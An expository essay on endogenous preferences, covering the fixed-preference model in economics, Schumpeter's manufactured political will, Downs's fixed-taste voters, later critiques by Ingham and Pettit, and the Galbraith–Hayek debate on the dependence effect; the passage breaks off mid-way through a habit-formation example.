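# Endogenous preferences: when what people want depends on what they are offered

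## What it means for wants to depend on what is offered

A preference is endogenous when the process that serves it also helps form it. Economists call a quantity endogenous when their model explains it and exogenous when they take it as given, and they have mostly taken preferences as given. Under that assumption, shops sell people what they already want, voters vote for policies they already favor, and researchers can study both without asking where the wants came from. If what shops stock or parties propose shapes those wants, then sales figures and vote counts partly reflect the influence of the shops and parties.

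In *Endogenous Preferences*, a survey of how markets and other institutions affect people's tastes and values, Bowles (1998) traces the assumption of given wants to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In 1651, Hobbes asked his readers to imagine men who had sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without any earlier dealings with one another. Bowles considers this fiction unrealistic but grants it several virtues, including a healthy suspicion of governments that would like to engineer their citizens' characters.

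"Preference" here means a person's ranking of options, whether shown in choices, statements or later approval. (Bowles uses the word more broadly, for almost any lasting reason for behavior, including values and addictions.) The "offer" is the set of options that a person sees, receives or may choose from.

### The textbook model

In the model that economics students learn first, a choice has two ingredients. Constraints such as income and prices determine which options a person can have, and a ranking determines which of those the person takes. Write S for the offer and R for the ranking:

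choice = the option in S that stands highest in R

The ranking has to cover every pair of options and be consistent, so someone who puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. It need not be selfish. Economists have often built altruism into such rankings, as von Weizsäcker (2013) points out in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. But the model does require R to stay the same whatever S is. A new price or a longer menu may change what the person chooses, but not how they rank the options. With endogenous preferences, R itself depends on S, usually on past offers, so a change in the offer alters what the person can choose now and, eventually, how they rank it.

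Economists rely on the fixed ranking to make predictions. If a commuter's past choices reveal how she weighs cost against comfort, an economist can predict what she will do when bus fares rise. But if the higher fare also changes how much she likes buses, the prediction will be wrong, and the economist cannot estimate the size of the error from data collected before the fare rose.

Economists use the same ranking to judge outcomes, counting one policy as better than another if it gives people more of what they want. If preferences are endogenous, this standard can change with the policy being judged, and von Weizsäcker compares it to a measuring rod whose length varies with the table it is supposed to measure. He suspects that economists have held on to fixed preferences so stubbornly because they saw no other way to judge an economy by its members' own preferences rather than by a planner's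 views about which goods are worth having. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) takes up the same problem for large-scale interventions of the kind that environmental economists study.

According to Landwehr in *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two roles for preferences, prediction and evaluation. Von Weizsäcker's account includes a third, authority. A ballot counts whatever led the voter to mark it that way, and a free society treats decisions about what to buy or where to work the same way. These choices are legitimate because the person made them, and nobody is entitled to examine their causes. This is easy to accept when the causes are scattered through a person's upbringing and acquaintances, but much harder when the main cause is the party whose offer the choice approves.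 A government that shaped its voters' tastes and then won their consent would have valid ballots but a rather weak mandate. Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 complaint that voters lack the firm will on distant questions that consumers have about familiar goods challenges the authority of the vote in particular.

### What looks like a change of preference

A preference is endogenous if the offer, or the system that responds to the preference, has formed or changed the person's ranking of the options. A change in choices when the offer changes is not enough to show this, because the same thing happens in the textbook model, where the ranking is fixed. Several ordinary processes also affect choice data in ways that an observer could mistake for a change of taste.

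When people's wants change, they may simply have learned something about the world. Landwehr describes a person who buys fresh vegetables to get vitamins, wants vitamins for a healthy diet, and wants a healthy diet in order to live long. The person then learns from a reliable source that frozen vegetables contain far more vitamins, and switches to frozen while still wanting vitamins for the same reason. If the news had been that vitamins are harmful, the person would have stopped wanting vitamin-rich food but would still have wanted a long life. A determined defender of fixed preferences could explain every change of taste this way, as a revised belief about how to satisfy a deeper want that stays constant. Landwehr warns against the opposite extreme, in which theorists reduce all preferences to beliefs that discussion may revise, because that would leave no standard outside the discussion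 by which to judge its results.

Or they may have learned something about themselves. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, describe someone who has always avoided raw fish, tries sushi once and finds it delicious. They call this preference discovery, since the first bite revealed a liking that was already there. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, in *Preference Discovery*, distinguish this kind of learning from learning about objective circumstances. A diner can know every fact about the fish, its price and its preparation and still be wrong about whether she will enjoy it.

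A change in price, menu or the effort an activity takes can also change behavior while the person's ranking of the options stays the same. Suppose an employer pays someone to go to the gym for a few months and the person keeps going after the payments stop. Chapman and Gneezy point out that the person has learned where to park, when the pool is crowded and how long it takes to shower and change, so each visit now takes less effort. The person may therefore keep going without having come to like exercise more. Some of what economists call habit formation, the effect of past consumption on present desire, may be only this reduction in effort. Regular behavior also doesn't prove enjoyment. For such cases, Chapman and Gneezy propose an imaginary magic button that delivers the result of an activity without the activity. A coffee drinker who would press the button to get the caffeine without drinking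 the coffee wants to wake up and has not acquired a taste for coffee.

Finally, the wording or setting of a choice can sway it temporarily. Bowles compares paying a tax and receiving a public service with buying the same service on a market. The taxpayer is likely to feel entitled to the service and unlikely to weigh it against other goods, whereas the buyer readily compares prices. Such an effect would count as a change of preference only if it outlasted the setting, because a preference is of little use in explaining behavior if it applies only in the situation that produced it. Bowles thinks framing might have lasting effects if people keep repeating choices they first made under its influence, but he knows of no evidence that it does.

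### A test, and its limit

These alternatives suggest that, in a good test, the investigator must assign offers at random, wait, and then ask everyone to rank the same options with the same information.

Suppose an employer uses a lottery to give half the staff a free bus pass for a year and the other half a free bicycle. Some months after the scheme ends, everyone receives the same figures on travel times, costs and accidents, then ranks bus against bicycle at identical prices. The lottery matters because people who choose a bus pass for themselves probably liked buses to begin with. The delay lets the effect of slogans and novelty wear off. Identical prices and shared figures help control for differences in expense and beliefs, but not in effort. The cyclists are now fitter, so cycling takes them less effort, and a careful investigator would have to allow for that. If the bus group still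 ranks the bus higher than the cycling group does, the offer has had a lasting effect.

It remains unclear whether the year formed the preference or uncovered it. The investigator can give everyone printed travel times, but a person learns what it is like to ride the number 12 every morning only by riding it, and riding it may also change the person. To give both groups that knowledge, the investigator would have to give both groups both offers, and the difference between the groups would disappear.

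A partial remedy is to give half the people a year of bus and then a year of bicycle, and the other half the reverse. If the two halves end with similar rankings, the more natural explanation is that people discovered tastes they already had, although tastes formed by experience could also converge. If the order leaves a lasting difference, it becomes more likely that experience formed their tastes, but a year may still have been too short for some people to find out what they like. Chapman and Gneezy mention downhill skiing, which frightens and frustrates most beginners and becomes enjoyable only with some skill. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) shows in a formal model that people never learn some of their own tastes, because trying something new means giving up something else. There is therefore even less evidence outside experiments.

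No experiment on choices alone could settle whether experience reveals a preference or creates it. If everyone who drinks coffee daily for a month ends up liking it, they may have had a hidden liking all along, masked by the bitterness. Or the month may have created the liking, through familiarity or through the association of the taste with the lift that follows. Both accounts can predict the same ranking on every day of the month. The account a researcher finds natural depends a good deal on training, since economists' models usually assume stable tastes that people know, while psychologists' models often contain no stable underlying tastes at all, as *Preference Discovery* observes. The difference matters for evaluation because the later ranking corrects the earlier one, and deserves more weight, if the month uncovered a taste, but only replaces it if the month created one.

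### When each offer wins approval

Suppose that all the look-alikes have been ruled out for one member of staff. She knows the facts, she has tried both ways of getting to work, and the year really does change her taste. She rates the bus (A) and the bicycle (B) out of ten.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 | A |
| After a year of A | 9 | 3 | A |
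| After a year of B | 4 | 8 | B |

A planner who had seen only her initial ratings would predict that she would always swap a bicycle for a bus pass, but after a year of cycling she refuses. This failure of prediction is the milder problem, because a planner who knew how her tastes change could correct for it.

Evaluating the offers is harder. If the employer surveys her at the end of the year, she will prefer whichever option she received, by 9 to 3 or by 8 to 4. The employer can cite her satisfaction as proof of a good decision, but it would have been just as sincere after the opposite decision. When an offer produces the tastes by which it is judged, approval therefore cannot show which offer is better.

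Her opening ratings, the only ones this offer has not influenced, could serve as a fallback. They favor A by one point, and they reflect tastes that will be quite different in a year whichever way the lottery goes. Earlier offers presumably shaped those ratings too.

Comparing the end points also requires an assumption. A year of A leaves her at 9 with what she has and a year of B leaves her at 8, but calling A better on that basis assumes that her bus-loving self and her cycling self rate on the same scale. Her choices cannot confirm this, because they reveal only how she ranks the options. If we added two points to both ratings in the bottom row, making them 6 and 10, she would still choose B over A in exactly the same situations, yet B would now beat A by 10 to 9. Even if she lived with each in turn and we asked her which year was better, she would answer with whatever tastes she had by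 then. For this reason von Weizsäcker, who draws the same predicament with two sets of curves, keeps his main definitions to rankings. When he compares amounts of satisfaction across tastes to give a short proof, he marks it as an additional assumption.

He also rejects the conclusion that people should stay wherever they are. Economists have traditionally wanted to improve things, and a standard that justifies every status quo can't help them do that.

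The effect can also run the other way. Suppose that after a year of A she rates A at 3 and B at 9, and after a year of B she rates A at 8 and B at 4. Each offer makes her want the other, so both offers now fail the test of approval, which both passed before. An employer who follows her wishes will switch between bus and bicycle every year. Each switch is an improvement by the tastes she has at the time, yet two switches return her to the offer she started with.

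Von Weizsäcker calls such a series a circular improvement sequence. He defines preferences as adaptive if a person who prefers B to A while living with A still prefers B after living with B, which rules out a two-step loop. A Berliner who would rather live in Paris, for example, still prefers Paris after moving there. (The phrase "adaptive preference" more commonly describes people who stop wanting what they cannot have.) With three options, a loop is still possible. Suppose a person ranks the options B, A, C after a year of A; C, B, A after a year of B; and A, C, B after a year of C. She moves from A to B to C and back to A without regretting any move. To exclude such loops, von Weizsäcker has to add conditions on preferences, for instance that small changes in the goods or in tastes do not suddenly overturn a ranking.

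Someone who keeps asking for a change may still have stable preferences. A person who wants meat after a month of fish may have a single fixed ranking of whole sequences of meals, with varied sequences at the top. To test this, she can be offered a plan that alternates fish and meat, at the start and again after she has had each one. If she ranks alternation first every time, her preference is fixed, and the textbook model applies to plans instead of meals. The model does not apply if she asks for meat forever while she is eating fish and for fish forever while she is eating meat.

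## 1942: Schumpeter on weak wants in distant politics

The economist Schumpeter (1942) argued that voters seldom have a firm will about large national questions, and that politicians largely create the will they claim to follow. He made this argument in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, chapter XXI of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. Much of his case rests on a comparison between voters and shoppers.

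Schumpeter used "the classical doctrine" to mean the theory that the people decide political questions themselves, by electing representatives who carry out their common will and so achieve the common good. Probably nobody held all of it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* (2017), describes it as a composite of earlier ideas that belonged to no single thinker or school. But as Ingham (2016) points out in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, Schumpeter spends only the first few pages of the chapter on this easily criticized doctrine. After denying that rational argument could bring everyone to accept one common good, he turns to a more modest theory, in which the will of the people is whatever results from citizens' actual wants and opinions.

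Even the modest theory requires a lot of each citizen. She must know definitely what she stands for, and her will must be more than "an indeterminate bundle of vague impulses". She must correctly interpret the facts she can observe, sift what others tell her about the rest, and draw a prompt and logical conclusion about the issue at hand. She must do all this independently of pressure groups and propaganda, because a will that others have imposed on voters cannot be the starting point of the democratic process. In the notation of the textbook model, the ranking R must already exist when the campaign begins and must not depend on the offer S.

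Schumpeter says that whether citizens meet these conditions is a question of fact, which only a laborious appraisal of conflicting evidence could answer. His own appraisal is fairly casual. He cites Gustave Le Bon's psychology of crowds, which he considers overdrawn, and the economists' discovery that consumers are less rational than the textbooks claimed. The rest is mostly observation of the people around him, which Ingham calls "personal impressions and armchair speculations".

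### From the shoe shop to foreign policy

Economists had found that shoppers' wants were rather indefinite and that advertisers could sway them, so much that producers often seemed to direct their customers. This could be bad for markets as well as elections. Schumpeter accepts the finding but thinks repetition limits the harm to markets. People who make the same decision repeatedly feel the good and bad results and adjust. Housewives, he says, are hard to fool about food or clothing, and most of them insist on the exact article they want. Buyers of houses and cars learn to take advice from impartial experts.

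Schumpeter uses "irrational" narrowly here, to mean failing to act sensibly on a given wish, regardless of how worthy the wish is. If a factory girl craves finery, her spending on it may be perfectly rational, even though a professor may see it as proof of the advertiser's power.

Schumpeter works outward from these purchases. The citizen's family, business dealings, hobbies, friends and enemies are closest to him, along with any church, trade union or other group in which he takes an active part. He knows about these things without reading a newspaper, can do something about them, and feels responsible for the results. His wants here may be selfish or stupid, but they are fairly definite.

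People's sense of responsibility already weakens in local government. Schumpeter describes a decent man who shrugs at practices in the town hall that he would rather die than tolerate in his own office. Still, running a town resembles running a firm in many respects, and a grocer or a workman can form a defensible view about street cleaning from his own experience.

Voters also have a definite will about some national issues, above all those that promise them money, such as direct payments or protective tariffs. They respond to these promptly and rationally. But Schumpeter thinks voters with money at stake are corrupt judges of the issue and often poor judges even of their own long-run interests. The scale therefore ranks issues by how definite a will people have about them, not by how well they judge them.

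Schumpeter says people lose the "sense of reality" when they move beyond these to national and international questions with no plain link to anybody's private concerns. The dangers seem far off and may never materialize. A citizen has likes, dislikes, daydreams and grumbles about such questions, but these don't ordinarily amount to a will, by which Schumpeter means the mental counterpart of purposeful, responsible action. The citizen also has no task that would help him develop one. Schumpeter describes him as a member of "an unworkable committee, the committee of the whole nation".

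Schumpeter argues that citizens stay ignorant about politics because they have no effective will and no responsibility, rather than having weak wants because they know so little. His example is a lawyer who studies a brief with great care but reads the political news without applying his usual standards of criticism, though he has plenty of information in both cases. Schumpeter says that lectures, classes and discussion groups that try to teach people to use political information have achieved only a little, and he finds political ignorance more shocking among the educated than among the uneducated. If he is right, giving voters better information will change little.

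### What a bridge player has and a voter lacks

In a footnote, Schumpeter asks why people show so much more intelligence at a bridge table than in talking about politics. His answer is that card players have a definite task, rules that discipline them, and clear definitions of success and failure. Every mistake also has an immediate effect and can be traced at once to the player who made it. He doesn't explain how political behavior fails to meet these conditions, but it is easy to see.

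A citizen forming an opinion about a trade treaty has no task in the bridge player's sense, because nobody is waiting for her decision. She can contradict herself over dinner without consequence. If the treaty raises some incomes and lowers others over ten years, people will disagree about whether it succeeded. If it plainly fails, she can blame a recession, a drought or the other side's negotiators. Millions of people voted, and the result would almost certainly have been the same without her vote.

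The condition about mistakes has two parts. A player who sees her errors at once gets the information she needs to improve, and because she loses the points herself, she also has a reason to want it. A person can have one without the other. A historian may learn a great deal from a failed treaty that did her no harm, while an investor who loses his savings may never find out why. The ordinary voter usually lacks both the information and the reason to seek it.

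Professional politicians are in a position much closer to a bridge player's. They have a definite task, winning office, and they learn from the vote count whether they have succeeded. Skilled politicians therefore address voters who put little effort into politics.

### The manufactured will

Schumpeter argues that the typical citizen would tend to give in to prejudice and impulse in political matters even if nobody tried to influence him. Politicians, economic interests, idealists and people who enjoy staging political shows can also take advantage of his lack of critical attention. Within very wide limits, such groups can create the will of the people, and Schumpeter calls the result a manufactured will. To the extent that it prevails, he writes, the popular will is "the product and not the motive power" of politics.

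The methods are those of commercial advertising, such as repeated assertion and pleasant associations that bypass reasoning. Schumpeter thinks they work better in politics, because voters cannot test a policy as easily as consumers can test a product. Even the prettiest girl in the world on a poster cannot keep up the sales of a bad cigarette in the long run, because smokers can try it for the price of a packet and find that they dislike it. A country cannot try out a war before deciding whether to fight it. Even where the public can try out a policy at little expense, the effects are harder to interpret than the taste of a cigarette.

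Schumpeter does not expect facts and arguments to protect anyone from manipulation. Citizens absorb political information only if it connects with ideas they already hold, and these ideas are usually too vague to settle a particular issue. Someone who wants to persuade them must therefore make those ideas more definite, and will generally select or distort the facts to do so.

Schumpeter's account mixes several kinds of influence. A voter with no view about a distant border dispute may adopt her party's view, so the party's offer has formed her preference. Another voter, who has always wanted peace unless her country is attacked, may support a war because she believes her government's false report of an attack. The government has deceived her without changing how she ranks peace and war. Schumpeter's general remarks cover both cases, and he offers no way to tell which is more common.

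In the next chapter Schumpeter allows that leaders do not create every want they appeal to. Some groups have genuine wants, such as the wish of the unemployed for unemployment benefit, that can lie dormant for decades until a politician organizes them and adds suitable items to the party's program. An outsider would see much the same sequence if the politician had invented the demand, so in politics too it is hard to tell whether a preference was discovered or newly formed.

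Schumpeter's example of political leadership at its strongest is William Gladstone's Midlothian campaign. In 1879 the British Conservative government had good reason to expect to do well at the polls. Gladstone, who had resigned as leader of the Liberals years earlier, roused the country with speeches about Turkish atrocities, and the Liberals won a crushing victory. Schumpeter regards this as an unusually large example of what normally happens in a democracy. The campaign shows that a leader can change what voters demand, but many of those voters may already have hated massacres and learned from Gladstone that some had taken place.

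Schumpeter does not believe that the people supply the policies, so he defines democracy as a method of reaching political decisions in which individuals gain the power to decide by competing for votes. The voters' role is to install a government and occasionally to remove one.

### A genuine want can have a salesman behind it

Schumpeter grants that shoemakers may have helped create the desire for shoes by offering attractive footwear and campaigning for it, but he still calls it a genuine want. His contrast between consumers' and voters' wants is therefore not one between natural and artificial wants. In his twelfth footnote, he writes that all definite wants are products of the social environment and that past propaganda is among their causes. An economist may take them as given for a limited purpose, such as explaining today's prices, without assuming that they have no history.

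A want's origin therefore cannot determine whether it is genuine. The footnote suggests that a want is genuine if people have it now, independently of any current attempt to manufacture it. The passage about shoes suggests instead that a want is genuine if long experimenting has cleared it of its early irrationalities. Suppose that a campaign forty years ago taught a voter's parents to regard a foreign nation as treacherous, and that they passed the conviction on to her. Nobody is working on her today, so her hostility is genuine by the first criterion. But she has never had occasion to find out whether it is justified, so it does not meet the second. Schumpeter admits that his distinction is difficult and does not fit every case. His comparison with the cigarette depends on correction by experience, so the second criterion seems to matter more to his argument.

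The cigarette also shows the limits of such correction, since experience protects a smoker from a bad brand but does very little to protect him from smoking itself. He notices a harsh taste within a minute, but the damage to his lungs takes decades, and he cannot feel it happening or easily tell it from the effects of age.

A few pages earlier, Schumpeter writes that generation after generation may suffer from bad hygiene without connecting the suffering to the habits that cause it, because "objective consequences, however regular, of course do not produce subjective experience". Until the end of the eighteenth century, he says, even doctors did next to nothing to keep people with measles or smallpox away from others. He expects things to be worse when someone has an interest in hiding the cause. He does not apply this principle to cigarettes, but a cigarette manufacturer has that interest.

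The line between what experience corrects and what it does not therefore runs through both markets and politics:

| | Effects are quick and easy to trace | Effects are late or hard to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | the taste of a cigarette, the fit of a shoe | harm from smoking, the return on a pension plan |
| Political decisions | street cleaning, a direct payment | a trade treaty, an alliance |

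Schumpeter's comparison sets the upper left of this table against the lower right. He could answer that most purchases belong on the left and most great national decisions on the right, which is plausible, though he offers no count. He also has a better answer. A smoker who learns the truth can stop on his own and keep the whole benefit, so he has a strong reason to listen. A voter who learns that the treaty was a mistake remains bound by it unless many others change their minds too. In late-acting consumer goods the information is missing but the reason to seek it remains. (In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the other half of the comparison, by arguing that advertisers manufacture consumers' wants as well.)

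Schumpeter doesn't discuss a deeper problem, which is that experience can correct a choice only if it doesn't change the standard by which the person judges that choice. The employee in the earlier example approved of the bus after a year of riding it and of the bicycle after a year of cycling. Similarly, a smoker who perseveres with a harsh brand may come to like it, and its sales will then hold up because his taste has changed.

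Schumpeter himself treats later approval as evidence of what people wanted when he discusses Napoleon's religious settlement of 1801 and 1802. Napoleon imposed a compromise between church and state that neither the anticlerical nor the Catholic party could have accepted voluntarily, and it made his government much more popular. There is some evidence that, before the settlement, the peasants wanted their priests and processions but feared that the bishops would threaten the Revolution's land settlement. Without such evidence, the popularity of an imposed arrangement would not show whether the ruler had met people's wants or formed them.

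### Downs puts fixed tastes back

Fifteen years later the American economist Anthony Downs adopted the idea that parties compete for votes, but left out the idea that the voters' will is manufactured. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs 1957) sets out a model in which politicians want the income, prestige and power of office, and choose policies only to win votes. Downs assumes that each voter's "political taste structure" is "fixed", and that the voter supports the party that would serve those tastes best.

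Campaigns can change votes only because voters don't fully know what the parties have done or would do. Persuaders supply the facts that help their cause, and people with money can afford to supply more of them. The rich therefore have more than an equal share of influence, even if nobody lies. This influence changes voters' beliefs but not their tastes.

Downs argues that it can be rational for voters to stay ignorant. Suppose that getting the better party into office is worth $10,000 to a voter, and that her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million. Research that turned a certain mistake into a correct vote would be worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she is better off reading only what she comes across without effort. In his book of the same year, Downs writes that such a voter refuses to gather enough information "to discover his true views" (quoted by DBx, 2017, on the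 blog Cafe Hayek). The phrase implies that she already has these views but hasn't done the work of finding them.

Schumpeter would agree with Downs that the voter knows little and that her vote hardly matters, but he would deny that she already has true views to discover. If Downs is right, free and balanced information should bring votes into line with tastes that the campaign has not shaped. If Schumpeter is right, voters will mostly ignore the information, or see in it whatever a leader has prepared them to see. Since 1964, researchers have used surveys and field experiments to test how far voters' policy views follow the parties.

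The model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption of fixed tastes. Downs places voters on a left-right scale from 0 to 100. If most of them stand near the middle, two parties that start at 25 and 75 will both move toward 50, since each gains more votes there than it loses at its own end. If the voters cluster near the two extremes, the parties move apart, and each change of government reverses policy. The stability of democracy thus depends on where voters stand. In one footnote, Downs says that the distribution of voters can shift even in the short run, and that he holds it fixed to avoid discussing the historical and psychological causes. In another, he says that the alternatives on offer influence the preferences of new generations, so the number of parties helps determine where voters stand. Since he also argues that where voters stand helps determine the number of parties, the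 two footnotes together describe an endogenous preference, though his main argument sets it aside.

In *Schumpeterian Political Economy and Downsian Public Choice*, Wohlgemuth argues that Schumpeter's and Downs's theories of democracy are close to opposites, although economists often speak of a "Schumpeter-Downs theory." Downs credits Schumpeter as the inspiration for his book, but he quotes him only on how politicians serve the public incidentally while competing for power, and does not accept his views on leadership or irrationality. In Downs's simplest model, a party must adopt whatever position the middle voter already holds, much as a small farmer must accept the market price, whereas Schumpeter's leaders create the positions that voters hold. Wohlgemuth adds that the model fits badly with the ignorance Downs ascribes to voters, since it requires both parties to converge on the opinion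 of a voter who doesn't know her own opinion.

Wohlgemuth also objects to the idea that voters calculate how much information is worth getting. In one of Downs's examples, a voter considers paying 10 units for a piece of information, already knowing there is a one-in-ten chance that it will worsen her preferred party's standing by 100 units. Wohlgemuth thinks someone who knows that much about a report she hasn't read must already have done much of the work of informing herself. This seems a fair objection to the exact calculation, though people do judge roughly whether a newspaper is worth buying before they open it. The objection doesn't affect the simpler point that one vote almost never decides anything, which Wohlgemuth uses himself.

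His more important criticism is that voters can place themselves on the scale from 0 to 100 only after somebody has turned a vague grievance into an issue with recognizable sides. Wohlgemuth describes how political entrepreneurs do this. At first only a few people know or care about a problem. Then an activist or politician invests time and contacts in it, and larger parties and the media take it up. After that, ordinary citizens can have a position on it and expect others to have one.

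A follower of Downs could reply that the entrepreneur has only supplied information. Wohlgemuth himself stresses that political opinions combine people's wants with their theories about cause and effect. A campaign that changes only the theories will change which policies people favor but not their aims, as the news about frozen vegetables did for the shopper who wanted vitamins. Downs's assumption is much easier to defend for a few broad aims than for the hundreds of policies on which parties compete.

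### Control without an independent will

Schumpeter concluded that democracy cannot mean that the people rule in any obvious sense. Ingham accepts Schumpeter's unflattering view of voters for the sake of argument but denies that this conclusion follows. By his definition, the people control a policy if it would be enacted whenever they collectively wanted it, even if they don't currently want anything. An autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank controls monetary policy even if he has no opinion about interest rates, because the banker would obey him if he formed one.

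Manipulation need not remove such control either. Suppose an adviser can make the autocrat believe anything about unemployment. The adviser manipulates him because the autocrat makes the decisions. Ingham argues that the comparison with advertising supports the same conclusion. Advertisers influence how a shopper spends her money, but nobody infers that she has no control over the money or that taking it from her would be harmless.

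Ingham grants that if the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy, the adviser would be the real ruler. Likewise, the people do not rule if some elite can make them want whatever policy it chooses. Ingham thinks competition normally prevents this, since rival elites pull in different directions, and if all the parties backed a policy that lacked independent popular support, one of them could win votes by opposing it. This last argument is weakest on the distant questions that worried Schumpeter. Where voters have no independent view, a rival party has no latent opposition to appeal to and would have to create it. Competition could then stop any one group from dominating public opinion, but that opinion might still depend on the competing groups as a whole.

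In *Three Mistakes about Democracy*, Pettit (2015) asks that the people control government as well as influence it, and he names one of the mistakes after Schumpeter. He explains the difference with a traffic junction. A passerby who stands in the road and waves his arms will influence the cars, probably by causing chaos. A police officer who gives the same signals controls them, because the drivers respond as she intends. Schumpeter, as Pettit reads him, leaves the people with the passerby's kind of influence over government.

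Pettit argues that the people could control government if elections and other constraints forced it to respect standards that the whole community shares. They would act like a cowboy who rides behind the herd and steps in only when an animal strays. In his 2017 article he accepts that preferences are too messy and too easy to manipulate for mass democracy to carry out a common will, and he relies on constitutional limits and on citizens' power to contest decisions. A voter with no stable opinion about tariffs can still help make it unthinkable for a government to cancel an election. In his lecture *Democracy* (2024), Pettit still objected to the purely electoral definition, and observed that the *Federalist Papers* favored elections but did not regard them as democratic.

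The shared standards might be manufactured too. Pettit expects them to emerge from public debate, because people who argue need some common ground, though he makes an exception for lobby groups that work in secret. Schumpeter had described political reasoning as largely an effort to turn certain propositions into axioms and "to put others out of court", so on his view the standards are among the first things a skilled politician will try to shape. Pettit does have the considerable advantage that a cancelled election is a definite event with a known author, which citizens can recognize the same day. In that respect it resembles a mistake at the bridge table more than the effects of a trade treaty.

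### The long run and the referendum

Schumpeter concedes that manufacturers of opinion have limited power. He sees truth in Lincoln's saying that nobody can fool all the people all the time, and he allows that public opinion often becomes quite reasonable given time. But he answers that history consists of a series of short-run situations. Voters who come to regret a war cannot undo it. This reply is strong for irreversible decisions but much weaker for something like the level of unemployment relief, which a parliament can adjust every year.

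Even then, voters must be willing to punish failure. Egidi (2023), in *The internal fragility of representative democracy*, argues that people who identify strongly with a party often keep supporting it after it breaks its promises. They resemble smokers who know the cigarette is bad but stay loyal to the brand. Egidi uses Schumpeter's ideas to explain the recent success of populist leaders who make short-term promises. His account is a theoretical interpretation, and he does not measure how much of that success is due to manipulation.

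In another footnote, Schumpeter remarks that the limits might show more clearly if countries decided more issues by referendum, and that politicians presumably know why they dislike the idea. This fits poorly with the rest of the chapter, which blames human nature for the weakness of the public will. If referendums would make voters harder to lead, part of that weakness must come from how rarely voters get to decide. Ingham cites critics, including the political theorist Carole Pateman, who make the related complaint that Schumpeter neglected what people might learn by taking part in politics.

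Schumpeter agrees that the classical doctrine roughly fits the facts in Switzerland, but he attributes this to a peaceful society of peasants with simple, stable problems and no great decisions to make. The Swiss also had long practice in voting directly on issues, so his example cannot show whether the society or the practice made the difference.

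## 1958 to 1988: economists dispute whether tastes can be treated as fixed

Schumpeter thought repeated experience would discipline shoppers' wants, even where a producer had helped create them. The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith was much less confident of this. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that production in a rich country increasingly creates the wants it then satisfies. If so, economists can't use those wants as evidence that more production benefits people.

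Galbraith's opponents had a strong position because no economist could prove that a person's wants grow less urgent as he gets richer, however obvious it seems. No one could show that hunger hurts a poor man more than envy of a neighbor's car hurts him ten years later, when he is richer. Galbraith conceded this and made an argument that did not need the comparison. He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. If the demons come from nowhere, everyone should applaud his efforts to find the goods. But if he cultivates the demons himself, and every purchase stirs them up further, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons".

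Galbraith accepts that a want can have a bizarre or even immoral origin and still deserve to be satisfied. He objects only when the process of satisfying wants also creates them, which he calls the dependence effect. This can happen passively, as when one household buys a new car and the neighbors then want one too, or actively, through advertising and salesmanship.

A purchase shows that someone who already wants a good prefers having it to going without. It doesn't show whether she is better off than if she had neither the want nor the good, which is the comparison we need to judge whether production has benefited her. Galbraith illustrates this with a town doctor who knocks down pedestrians with his car to keep the hospital full. The injured pedestrians are better off in the hospital than in the road, but they would have been better off if he hadn't hit them.

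Galbraith formally concludes only that economists can no longer assume that welfare is greater at a higher level of production, since it may be the same. Elsewhere in the chapter he goes further, arguing that wants cannot be very urgent if advertising can shape them, because nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food. His evidence for the power of advertising is thin. He notes that spending on advertising rises with spending on production, and in a later edition he puts the American total for 1987 at about $110 billion, not all of it aimed at creating wants. But firms with more to sell might advertise more simply to take customers from one another.

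### Hayek and the novels of Jane Austen

In *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) agreed with Galbraith that many wants are created but denied that this makes them worthless. He argued that nearly all wants would fail Galbraith's test, since the innate ones are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. If created wants were worthless, literature would be worthless too, because nobody had an independent desire for it before somebody produced some. Hayek admitted that his own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow did not originate with him, and he pointed out that schools deliberately create such tastes in the young.

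This refutes the claim that a want matters little because production gave rise to it. It doesn't rescue the inference from sales to benefit. Most people would agree that a reader with books is better off than someone with neither the books nor the taste for them, but they do not learn this from book sales, which could be just as high for a worthless craze. They rely on a view about what reading adds to a life, and economists had hoped to manage without views of that kind. (From 1982 onward, philosophers and economists debated which preferences should count when preferences move.)

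Hayek also denied that producers control what people want. Each producer tries to, he argued, but so do all the others, and consumers learn more from one another than from any salesman. He accused Galbraith of using vague phrases, such as wants being the "fruits of" production, to suggest control without asserting it. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers will want.

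The reply from competition is stronger for brands than for whole classes of goods. Two carmakers' campaigns may cancel each other out when buyers choose between their models while both make driving look attractive, and nobody spends comparable sums promoting clean parks. Such an imbalance would be enough to support Galbraith's argument that the country should spend more on public services and less on private goods, but neither man measured it.

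They also differed implicitly on whether a shopper looking at a display already has a preference. In Hayek's account, people without firm habits look at what their neighbors do and what the shops show, then choose what they like best, which seems to imply that the liking already existed. In Galbraith's account, the shopper has no such liking until the campaign creates one. The purchases could be identical in both cases, as with the coffee drinker in the first section.

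### A habit that fades

Other economists modeled changing tastes mathematically. Alfred Marshall had already noted that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, but he excluded such cases from his theory by assuming that character had no time to change. In the 1970s, several economists dropped that assumption. Robert Pollak worked out how demand changes when consumption forms habits. Herbert Gintis objected that schools and workplaces help form the preferences by which economists judge them. Peter Hammond studied when choices made under changing tastes become stable, and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked whether economists could still call an outcome an improvement when tastes had changed.

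A small example shows how the habit models work. Suppose that a woman has 100 a week to spend on restaurant meals (x₁) and everything else (x₂), and that both prices are 1. Each week she makes the following number as large as she can:

½ log(x₁ − h) + ½ log(x₂), where h is half of last week's x₁

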